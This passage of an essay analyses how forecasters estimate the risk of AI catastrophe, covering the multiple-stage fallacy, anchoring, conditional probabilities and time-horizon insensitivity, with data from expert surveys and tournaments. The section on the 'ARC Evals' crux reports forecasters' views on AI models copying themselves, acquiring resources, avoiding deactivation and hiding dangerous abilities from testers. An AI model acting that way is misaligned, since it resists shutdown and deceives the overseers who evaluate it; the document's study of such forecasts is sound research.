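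By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*. Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to condition on the earlier stages, and imagined the Trump of August 2015 facing the last two instead of a candidate who had already surprised everyone four times.

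The example is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky picked it after the forecast had gone wrong. Market prices in March also reflected much more than Trump's passing four stages, including the polls and his rivals' withdrawals. A coherent forecaster could have put the probability of his passing the last two stages, given the first four, at 40% in August and 75% in March.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis has three parts, and they apply to Carlsmith's premises with different force.

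Yudkowsky says people avoid high probabilities and drift towards the middle of the scale, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. In Carlsmith's chain, only the sixth premise gets more than 80%. An overall 50% chance of catastrophe requires the six premises to average about 89%, and it feels rash to give six estimates that high about the year 2070.

But people who are willing to use high numbers can still get a high answer from this format. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called Carlsmith's 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reached about 77% from three steps of 85%, 95% and 95%. The drift to the middle also lowers the total only when the steps are in fact likely. A skeptic who privately thinks a step has a 0.1% chance, but feels that 1% is as low as a reasonable person can go,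 makes the product ten times too high.

**Failing to condition on earlier steps** is probably the most serious of the three, and a small model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the world is "fragile" and an 80% chance that it is "robust". Each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening in a fragile world and a 30% chance in a robust one. Before anything has happened, every step has the same probability, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. Multiplying the four 42% probabilities together gives 3.1%.

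The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 13.8%, more than four times the 3.1% that results from using 42% for every step. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is fragile, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 42% to 56%, 72% and 82%. A forecaster who gives 42% each time will get the wrong answer even if they understand the world correctly.

Carlsmith made some allowance for this, writing that the fourth premise becomes a lot more likely once the second and third hold. The problem looks worst for the fifth premise, because forecasters have to imagine that companies have deployed AI systems which then did a trillion dollars of damage, and to reconsider their beliefs about how careful companies and governments are. The superforecasters' 5% may not reflect much reconsidering. But conditioning doesn't always raise the next probability. A disaster on that scale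 would probably bring bans, recalls and new laws, and Carlsmith discusses such reactions as a reason humanity might recover.

**Leaving out other routes.** A product gives the probability that every listed step happens. If the catastrophe can also happen some other way, the product is only a lower bound on P(U), just as P(c)P(U|c) is for a single crux. Carlsmith said that his premises yield lower bounds, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit them. This implies that he puts the chance of such a catastrophe at only 1% or 2% if at least one step fails. Someone who puts it at 10% should add nearly ten points to the total. A product is a lower bound on a person's P(U) only if it uses conditional probabilities they actually hold, and it may be too high if they overstated one of them.

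### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, and that he saw no other significant route to success. He also denied padding the list out of motivated skepticism, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

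Kaufman conceded that it is really hard to imagine a string of surprising successes and absorb what they would mean, and that the various "other" reasons for failure in his first version had added up to 75%. But he thought people have little to base an estimate on when they judge something large and uncertain directly, and that listing the steps at least makes them think about each one. Businesses forecast sales this way, by estimating what share of customers will get through each stage of a purchase, and he said this works much better than guessing the final share.

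That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a business can observe thousands of customers at each stage, while nobody has observed even one civilisation going through Carlsmith's stages. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting tournament, who remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. That evidence also comes from questions that resolved quickly, where forecasters could find out whether their steps were any good.

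Another commenter objected to the word "fallacy", which could refer to breaking an event into stages or to making mistakes while doing so. The ambiguous name makes it easy to dismiss a chain without finding anything wrong with it. A critic who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is too low should be able to say which premise he underestimated or which route he missed.

### Unpacking and support theory

Adding routes to disaster tends to have the opposite effect from adding steps. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in 1994 with *support theory*, according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A over its alternative B is

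s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases is called *unpacking*. According to the theory, a list usually has more support than the general description because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

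The same could happen with AI. Suppose a person has 10 units of support for "AI catastrophe" and 90 for "no AI catastrophe", and so says 10%. If a researcher instead lists deliberate takeover, human misuse and accident, and these get 6, 5 and 4 units, the answer rises to 15/(15 + 90), or about 14%, even though the risk is the same. If the researcher asks about each route separately and adds up the answers, the total can rise further. Kaufman gives the example of someone who says 50% for a war, 50% for a war with Russia and 50% for a war with China. Unless they think any war would be against both countries at once, their last two answers imply a more than 50% chance of war.

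A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, draws the parallel with Yudkowsky's complaint. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical person who never gives a step more than 80% or a route less than 1%, but is otherwise accurate. The steps are equally likely, as are the routes, and at most one route can occur.

| Number of parts | Steps to an event with a true probability of 50% | Routes to an event with a true probability of 5% |
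|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 20% |

With 20 parts, the person judges the unlikely event far more probable than the likely one. These limits are not extreme, since many sensible people would hesitate to give more than 80% to any claim about AI in 2070, or less than 1% to any route that a serious researcher had proposed.

The same argument can be described as steps to disaster or as routes to safety. All six premises in Carlsmith's chain must hold for his disaster to happen, so the failure of any one of them avoids it. Carlsmith also wrote out this positive version, and got a probability of about 95% that humanity avoids the catastrophe in his argument. Soares thought the argument should run the other way, with survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. If people fall back on a comfortable number such as 80% for each step,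 this choice greatly changes the result. Six steps to disaster then give a 26% chance of disaster, while six requirements for survival give a 74% chance of it.

The adversarial collaboration provides a rough test of unpacking on extinction itself. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants separately about extinction by 2100 from an AI's deliberate action, an AI's unintended effects and human misuse of AI. The concerned group's medians were 12%, 3% and 0.5%, which add up to 15.5%, below the group's median of 20% for existential catastrophe as a whole. The skeptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, which add up to 0.06%, below their median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

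In both groups, the estimates for the parts added up to less than the overall estimate, which is not what we would expect from unpacking. However, the overall question also counted a collapse without extinction, and sums of medians are as unreliable as products of medians. The participants had also made an overall forecast at the start of the project, whereas half of Tversky and Koehler's students saw the list without having made one.

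## Anchoring on the unconditional answer

Coherence checks can't show whether a person has anchored their conditional answers on their P(U). *Anchoring* is psychologists' term for giving an answer too close to a number one has just stated or seen.

It is hard to judge when an estimate is "too close" under that definition. P(U) is the right starting point for estimating P(U|c), and if the crux is uninformative, the two estimates should be equal. A small difference between them is a sign of anchoring only if the person had good reason to adjust further.

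### How anchors work

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked the subjects watching what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although neither group had any reason to think the number was relevant to the question.

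In another experiment from the same paper, the subjects produced the anchor themselves, which is closer to a forecaster's situation. Students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by far too little.

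That explanation is *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at the anchor, move in the right direction and stop at the first value that seems acceptable. A forecaster at 20% who hears about an alarming test result would move up through 22% and 25% and stop when the number no longer felt too low. The main alternative is *selective recall*, in which considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts influence the next answer. A forecaster who has spent an hour assembling reasons for 20% will still have those reasons in mind when answering the conditional question. Both processes could operate at once.

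Professional experience does not seem to protect people from anchoring. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1987 that a house's listing price influenced estate agents' valuations even after the agents had toured the house. This finding may not apply to AI researchers estimating the probability of extinction. None of the AI-risk studies described so far randomly assigned some experts to answer a conditional question without first giving an overall forecast. Showing anchoring would require that comparison, so the case for it among AI-risk experts rests on analogy and indirect signs.

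### Experiments on conditional probabilities

Psychologists have studied how people judge conditional probabilities, but mostly with students and not to test for anchoring. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) examined whether people do the division in the ratio formula, P(A and B)/P(B), in their heads. Forty-five students briefly saw sets of coloured shapes and estimated, for example, how likely a randomly chosen shape was to be square if it was red. The true answers were 33%, 67% or 89%, and the students' averages were 35%, 63% and 82%. Dividing the same students' estimates of P(A and B) by their estimates of P(B) gave 70%, 93% and an impossible 103%.

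The students evidently didn't divide to get their direct answers, which were much better than the calculated ones. The researchers found a similar discrepancy when they asked 557 people online about future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 if NASA merged with the European Space Agency by 2030. The direct answers averaged 45% and the calculated ones 91%. Nobody in that experiment gave an unconditional probability for the main event, so it didn't test whether such an answer would act as an anchor.

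Anchoring might arise from the way people imagine the condition. Zhao and colleagues discuss the possibility that people imagine "the actual state of affairs except that B holds", and then judge how likely A is in that world. Someone who does this starts with the world behind their unconditional answer and changes one thing. If they don't consider what else would be different if B held, their conditional answer will be close to their unconditional one.

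A later experiment found almost exactly this lack of movement. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked 60 students about the results of the 1992 US presidential election in individual states, in three groups of 20:

| Group | Average probability for the second state |
|---|---|
| Heard no condition | 51% |
| Supposed that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) another state | 53% |
| Watched the experimenter look up that he had won (or lost) it | 64% |

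The researchers always asked how likely the second state was to have the same result as the first, and the two results matched in 60% of the pairs. The students who learned a result therefore changed their estimates by about the right amount, while those who only supposed it hardly changed theirs. If AI forecasters behave the same way, their conditional answers will understate how much they would change their estimates once they learned the test result.

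But this was probably not anchoring on a stated answer, because the students who supposed a result had never given an unconditional one. The researchers suggest a "deficit of imagination". Another possible explanation is that each student went through five pairs of states, so by the end the learners knew five real election results and the supposers knew none. In two earlier experiments with decks of cards, supposing led to less accurate answers than learning, but not consistently to more timid ones.

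Random error could also make people look anchored. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that people follow probability theory, but with noise. In a simple version, a person judges a probability by recalling cases and misreads each one with probability d, so a true belief p is reported on average as (1 − 2d)p + d. If d is 10%, a person whose true belief moves from 20% to 40% reports 26% and then 42% on average. The movement shrinks from 20 points to 16 even though the first answer doesn't influence the second. Noise of that size can't fully explain the answers of AI skeptics, because it would keep their average answers above 10%, and many of them say 0.1%.

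### A test using odds

As with coherence gaps, percentage points are a poor measure of movement when people start from very different probabilities, so odds are better. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For example, a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

Bayes' rule gives P(U|c) = P(c|U)P(U)/P(c), and the same rule for "not U" has the same P(c) underneath. Dividing one by the other removes it:

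odds of U given c = odds of U × P(c|U) / P(c|not U).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how often the crux happens in futures with the catastrophe to how often it happens in futures without it. Anyone who gives P(U) and P(U|c) implies a likelihood ratio, whether or not they thought about one, and we can calculate it from those two probabilities.

For example, someone who goes from 20% to 25% after a bad test result has moved from odds of 0.25 to 0.333, a factor of 1.33. They must believe that a bad result is only a third more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. That may be reasonable if, for instance, they think the test is poor. But if they also say that the test is excellent and that harmless systems almost never fail it, their 25% is much too low. The calculation can't prove that they anchored, but it replaces a vague suspicion that they moved too little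 with a specific claim about the test, which they can accept or reject.

### The METR pilot

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI systems that do AI research would greatly speed up AI progress.

*Effective compute* is a measure of AI progress that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, which would be a threefold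 acceleration.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% (odds × 1.03) | 18% (odds × 2.5) |
| AI exceeds human performance on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Not significantly different | Not significantly different |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% (odds × more than 4) | Some were much more skeptical |

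An expert who held both medians for month-long projects would have to believe that success on these projects is only 3% more likely in futures with a threefold acceleration than in futures without one. For example, if it happens in 60% of the futures without an acceleration, it happens in about 62% of those with one. This looks strange, because the acceleration is supposed to come from AI systems doing research. The superforecasters' factor of 2.5 is easier to understand, since it would fit someone who expects success in 30% of the futures without an acceleration and 76% of those with one.

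METR describes these results as convergence, and the gap between the medians shrank from 12 points to 2.5, but nearly all of that change came from the superforecasters. The convergence would be less reassuring if the experts stayed at 20% because they had already given that answer.

### Other reasons for staying near 20%

The experts may have expected the success anyway. If someone already considers an event nearly certain, learning that it happened can't change their forecast much. This is clearly part of the explanation for RE-Bench. One participant called the required score "very likely to happen" and regarded superhuman coding as roughly the baseline scenario, and another gave it at least a 50% chance.

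Suppose that a threefold acceleration can't happen unless AI first succeeds at month-long projects. By the law of total probability, an expert who gives the acceleration a 20% chance overall and a 20.5% chance after that success must then have put the chance of success at 20/20.5, or about 98%. An expert who gives the same two answers but puts the chance of success at 80% is committed to an 18% chance of the acceleration without it, so failure would hardly change the forecast either.

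A 98% forecast would be remarkable for an event due by 2027, given how experts have done on similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a different panel's forecasts, made in late 2025, for a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a commenter, this was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. These experts underestimated progress rather than treating it as nearly certain. The eight in the pilot may have been more bullish, which their probabilities for the condition itself would show.

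**They may have thought the success was not enough.** The definition of the acceleration partly supports this. The last two-year period before 2029 is 2027 and 2028. If AI systems first succeeded at month-long projects late in 2027, after ordinary progress until then, 2028 alone would have to bring five years' worth of progress. Both groups also doubted that the growth of physical computing power would speed up much, so better algorithms would have to supply nearly all of the acceleration. If algorithms had accounted for half of the earlier growth, they would have to improve five times as fast for the total to grow three times as fast.

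An expert could therefore coherently think that the success would matter a great deal for the 2030s but very little for this question. The panel condition is harder to reconcile with this view, because the same experts raised their probabilities above 50% under that condition, with the same deadline. They may have thought that a panel would agree only if AI systems could do the whole job, including the parts that a test with month-long projects leaves out.

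**The median may hide large movements.** With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers. The other six experts could all have multiplied their odds by three or more, or moved in different directions, without changing it, as long as none crossed the middle two. METR warns that some of the pilot's summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The individual answers are better evidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute's longer write-up covers them.

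Given these alternatives, the pilot is weak evidence of anchoring. The experts went from an initial 20% to just over 50% under the panel condition, so the first forecast did not stop them from adjusting when they thought a condition was important. They may still have been anchored, because anchored people do adjust, but too little. They might have said 80% if they had not been asked for an overall forecast first.

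The pilot's questions about society show why movement should be measured in odds. Participants also forecast four extreme events, including a COVID-level disaster and a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions. In percentage points the superforecasters barely moved, which could easily be mistaken for anchoring. But tripling the odds moves a forecast from 18% to about 40%, or from 0.4% to 1.2%, and both changes reflect the same judgment about the strength of the evidence.

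Developments since the survey are relevant to its conditions but don't clearly meet the most interesting one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing very large software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results are easy to check. Its author estimates that the tasks AI completes half the time are about 20 times longer for this kind of work than for METR's own tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. That is impressive, but the condition in the pilot was about open-ended research, where much of the difficulty is in checking the result.

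There are also signs of the mechanism the pilot was meant to examine. The AI company Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa uses this report to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers there can do. This does not imply a threefold acceleration in effective compute, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.

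### What people take a condition to mean

People can imagine quite different scenarios when given the same condition. In the written reasons from the METR pilot, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split. The two groups therefore disagreed about the consequences partly because they interpreted the condition differently.

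The most important ambiguity is whether the condition is evidence or an intervention. On the *evidential* reading, a person imagines learning that c has happened and considers everything it would reveal about the world. On the *interventional* reading, they imagine someone making c happen while everything else stays as it was, and consider only its effects. The probability rules define P(U|c) in the evidential sense.

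The answers can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster considering a safety law thinks there is a 20% chance that AI develops in an alarming way.

| | Alarming development | Ordinary development |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 40% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 30% | 1% |

The overall risk is 7.9%. Learning that the law has passed should raise the estimate to 20.3%, because governments would probably have acted only if something alarming had happened. But imposing the law regardless of circumstances would lower the risk to 6.8%.

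The interventional answer is also very close to the unconditional one. A researcher who wanted the conditional answer, 20.3%, and received the interventional one, 6.8%, might suspect anchoring when the forecaster had answered a different question. The same misunderstanding can produce a coherence gap. The forecaster's interventional answers are 6.8% with the law and 9.6% without it. Weighted by the law's 24% chance of passing, they average 8.9%, a percentage point above the forecaster's overall estimate.

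Rosenberg and colleagues recognised this ambiguity in the adversarial collaboration. They asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which can be read either way. From the written reasons, they thought that most participants had chosen the evidential reading. Still, all 11 concerned participants said they would be less worried if a crux about AI regulation came true. They could have meant that regulation works, or that its passage would show that governments had taken the danger seriously.

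### The "ARC Evals" crux

The crux named after ARC Evals, now called METR, produced the widest range of reactions. It would come true if, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project concluded that leading AI models could plan effectively for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

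The table shows five of the 22 participants, under the aliases the researchers gave them. The last column is calculated from the previous two columns.

| Participant | Chance of the finding | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk given the finding | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ume (concerned) | 6% | 60% | 3% | Divided by 48 |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | × 1.5 |
| Gus (skeptic) | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | × 10 |
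| Kim (skeptic) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | × 260 |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | × 1.1 |

Kim and Gus are the clearest counterexamples to a general claim that people stay near their first answer. Both took the finding as evidence about what AI systems are like. Gus thought it would mean people were building networks that act independently and are hard to control. Kim worried that a single mistake could release an AI virus that nobody could find. Most skeptics, though, expected much smaller changes, and two expected none.

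Ume's answer is less perverse than it seems, given what would have to be true for an organisation to publish the finding. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to run such a test in a sufficiently open environment. If someone did, a dangerous system would produce this finding only if it were clever enough to evade people, not clever enough to cause a catastrophe, and foolish enough to reveal itself. Ume thought a system that demonstrated these abilities was more likely to be a friendly one cooperating with its testers.

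The odds calculation shows how strong this belief has to be. Ume's numbers imply a 0.3% chance of the finding in futures that end in catastrophe and a 14.5% chance in the others. The answers are coherent and certainly aren't anchored, but they assume that a dangerous system is very unlikely to perform badly at hiding. A company would be unwise to rely on that assumption.

Other participants also treated the finding as information about the people doing the testing. Zoe, in the concerned group, would have been a bit less worried, because it would mean evaluators were working well enough to discover such behaviour by 2030. Blake thought it would mainly show whether evaluators could pressure a model into acting in a way they considered suspicious. Eve, another skeptic, saw "powerful incentives for safety organizations to conclude such a thing has technically occurred".

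Blake's stated distrust of the test is enough to explain why the estimate barely moved, since a test that would often give a positive result for harmless systems has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Blake had forecast only a 15% chance of the finding, so the small movement can't be because Blake already expected it. Blake may still have anchored on the unconditional answer and found reasons afterwards.

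Some of the difference between the groups could arise even if everyone agreed on the risk given each possible test result. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with pointing out that people's expectations about AI affect which version of an event they imagine. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 30% after an alarming demonstration and 1% after one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. If one expects 60% of positive findings to be alarming and the other expects 5%, their conditional answers will be 18.4% and about 2.5%. More precise wording of the crux would reduce this difference but probably not remove it.

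All 11 concerned participants would have changed their forecasts given the finding: eight would have become more worried and three less. These reactions don't show in the group's median, which was 25% both at the start of the project and given the finding, and so looks like perfect anchoring. An appendix describes the median *change* as a rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, which are Yael's figures.

### The economic growth crux

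The participants were even more divided about explosive economic growth, which they defined as world output at least 15% above its previous peak in some year by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned participants were split five to six.

Vincent, in the concerned group, would go from about 30% to 60%, more than tripling the odds, and reasoned that AI systems useful enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with systems able to destroy the world. Stella, the participant mentioned earlier who gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe after such growth, had read the detailed rules for the question, which excluded anything produced by AI that was not under human control. Under those rules, 15% growth would mean that people had learned to control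 extremely capable systems, and Stella found it hard to see how they would then lose control of later ones.

Xander, also concerned about AI, reasoned similarly that a year of such growth would mean that very powerful AI existed and had not killed everyone during that year, so the risk would fall to perhaps 25%. Flint, a skeptic, saw no link between growth and extinction and kept the same estimate.

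Vincent, Stella and Xander all used the growth as evidence but disagreed about what it was evidence of, so reducing anchoring would not bring their answers together. The concerned group's median given explosive growth was 26%, one point above its initial forecast. That multiplies the odds by about 1.05, close to the experts' factor of 1.03 in the METR pilot. Yet by the project's own measure, the answer to this question would have been the most informative one for the concerned participants.

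## Insensitivity to time span, severity and size of change

*Scope insensitivity* means giving nearly the same answer to questions that differ greatly in time span, severity or size. Forecasters can do this without anchoring on an earlier number. Questions about AI risk may differ in the length of the period (catastrophe by 2050 or by 2100), the severity of the outcome (a tenth of humanity dead or nearly everyone), or the strength of the condition (AI that assists workers or AI that outperforms them).

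Under the probability rules, a longer period can't make an event less likely, and a severe outcome can't be more likely than a milder one that includes it. A stronger condition, however, can move a forecast in either direction, as in the earlier argument about explosive growth. The rules don't determine how far an answer should move, so a coherent set of answers can still be badly insensitive.

### Birds, lakes and the Assad regime

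Economists found this problem in *contingent valuation* surveys, which put a price on things that nobody sells by asking people, for example, how much they would pay to protect some part of nature. In a well-known survey from the early 1990s, three separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drowned in oil ponds each year. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88 for nets that would save the birds.

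The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the Good Judgment Project, attributes both such results and similar errors in forecasting to *attribute substitution*, in which people answer an easier question in place of the hard one (Tetlock 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*). For example, someone asked in early 2012 whether the Assad regime in Syria would fall by a given date could weigh the army's defections against the regime's well-armed supporters, find them about equal and say 50%, without ever using the deadline.

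The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this on the project's forecasters. She asked one randomly selected group how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six months, if the risk per month stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

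The regular forecasters' answers are an unusually extreme case. On other questions they responded to scope, but too little. The superforecasters did much better, although nobody in either group had seen both versions. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists scope sensitivity among the skills superforecasters acquire, and defines it as calibration "across regional, temporal, and quantitative dimensions". But they acquired it on questions that resolved within months, and they can't practice that way on forecasts for 2100.

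### The constant-hazard benchmark

The last column of the table comes from a simple model. Let h, the *hazard*, be the probability that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The probability that the event happens at some point in T years is therefore

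P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

When the total is small, this is close to hT, so doubling the period roughly doubles the probability. For larger totals the curve flattens, because an event can happen for the first time only once. A hazard of 5% a year gives a probability of 40% after ten years but only 64% after twenty.

Real risks can depart from this curve. The hazard of an AI catastrophe should rise over time if the dangerous systems don't exist yet, and fall if the danger is concentrated in a few years of transition, after which people have either lost control of AI or learned to keep it.

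Uncertainty about the hazard also flattens the curve, even if the hazard never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that catastrophe has a 2% hazard every year, and an 80% chance that it can't happen. Their probability of catastrophe is 7.9% within 25 years and 15.6% within 75 years. Applying the constant-hazard formula to the 25-year figure would give 22% for 75 years. The forecaster's lower figure is correct, because each decade without a catastrophe would be evidence that one can't happen.

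The benchmark is useful because a forecaster who departs from it is committed to a view about when the danger comes, and we can ask whether they hold that view. The departure alone doesn't show that the forecaster has made an error.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

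The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The table compares them with the probabilities the 2030 answer would imply if the hazard rate were constant, using horizons of about 4.5, 24.5 and 74.5 years from the survey.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, stated | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
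| Slow progress, constant hazard | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Rapid progress, stated | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, constant hazard | 1% | 5.3% | 15% |

Under rapid progress, these experts' answers follow the benchmark closely up to 2050 and then rise more slowly, so the experts did not simply ignore the dates. The implied annual hazard is about 0.22% until 2030, 0.21% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.11% after 2050. One would expect a fall of that size from people who think the transition is the dangerous period, or who aren't sure how dangerous AI is.

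The early years are harder to explain. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches the level of the best humans by 2030, so for much of the time before then the systems are weaker. Yet the implied hazard is as high in those years as in the twenty that follow. Perhaps the experts expect the first encounter with such systems to be especially dangerous. Or perhaps 1%, 5% and 10% are just the numbers that come to mind for "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "worth worrying about", and their agreement with the formula is partly luck. (These are also medians, and no single expert need have given all three.)

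In the same wave, forecasts of a much milder event were closer to the benchmark. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Conditional on such an event, they gave a 50% probability that it would happen by 2035 and 25% that it would happen by 2031. If the condition means an event by 2050, a constant hazard would give 50% and 32%. The experts seem to have expected a roughly steady risk that is slightly lower at first, which is sensible for accidents and cyberattacks.

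### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament depart from the benchmark in the opposite direction. The tournament's 169 participants discussed long-run risks in teams from June to October 2022. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports median forecasts for AI and the superforecasters' median forecasts for other dangers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

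| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 4.7% |
| Superforecasters: non-anthropogenic extinction | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.0038% |
| Superforecasters: AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters: AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.001% |
| AI experts: AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3.3% |
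| AI experts: AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.19% |

Extinction by natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, comes about as close as any danger to having a constant hazard. The superforecasters' answers fit the formula almost exactly for this risk and closely for nuclear catastrophe. Their 2100 figures for AI are about 20 times the benchmark for catastrophe and 400 times the benchmark for extinction. They evidently knew how to scale a risk with time and thought AI was different.

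In their written arguments, teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Someone who thinks it probably won't exist by 2030 should assign very little risk to the years before then, which would explain why the superforecasters' implied hazard for an AI catastrophe rises about thirtyfold after 2030.

A less flattering explanation is that distant forecasts are less likely to embarrass the forecaster. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. This could explain some of the increase in the experts' estimates. It is less convincing for the superforecasters, who were arguing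 that the risk was low and whose estimates rose by a larger factor.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall. These results don't yet show which group has the better curve.

### Catastrophe and extinction

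Extinction within five years would also count as a catastrophe, so dividing a group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives roughly the share of catastrophes that the group expects to kill nearly everyone. This share is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100 for the superforecasters, and 6%, 22% and 25% for the experts.

Both groups were sensitive to severity. The superforecasters' teams had argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to pursue the millions of people in remote places. These arguments fit the 1% well, but they fit the 18% less well unless the superforecasters also thought that AI systems later in the 21st century would be far better at overcoming such obstacles.

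Participants in the adversarial collaboration reacted to severity very differently. When the researchers asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the median skeptic said 1%, about ten times their forecast for existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant said 32%, compared with 20% to 25% for existential catastrophe. This could be insensitivity among the concerned participants, but it also follows from a view that many of them held. If AI systems become much more capable than people and turn against them, there isn't much reason to expect them to stop at 60%. (One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of this outcome and a 25% chance called for the same policy response, because both were far too high.)

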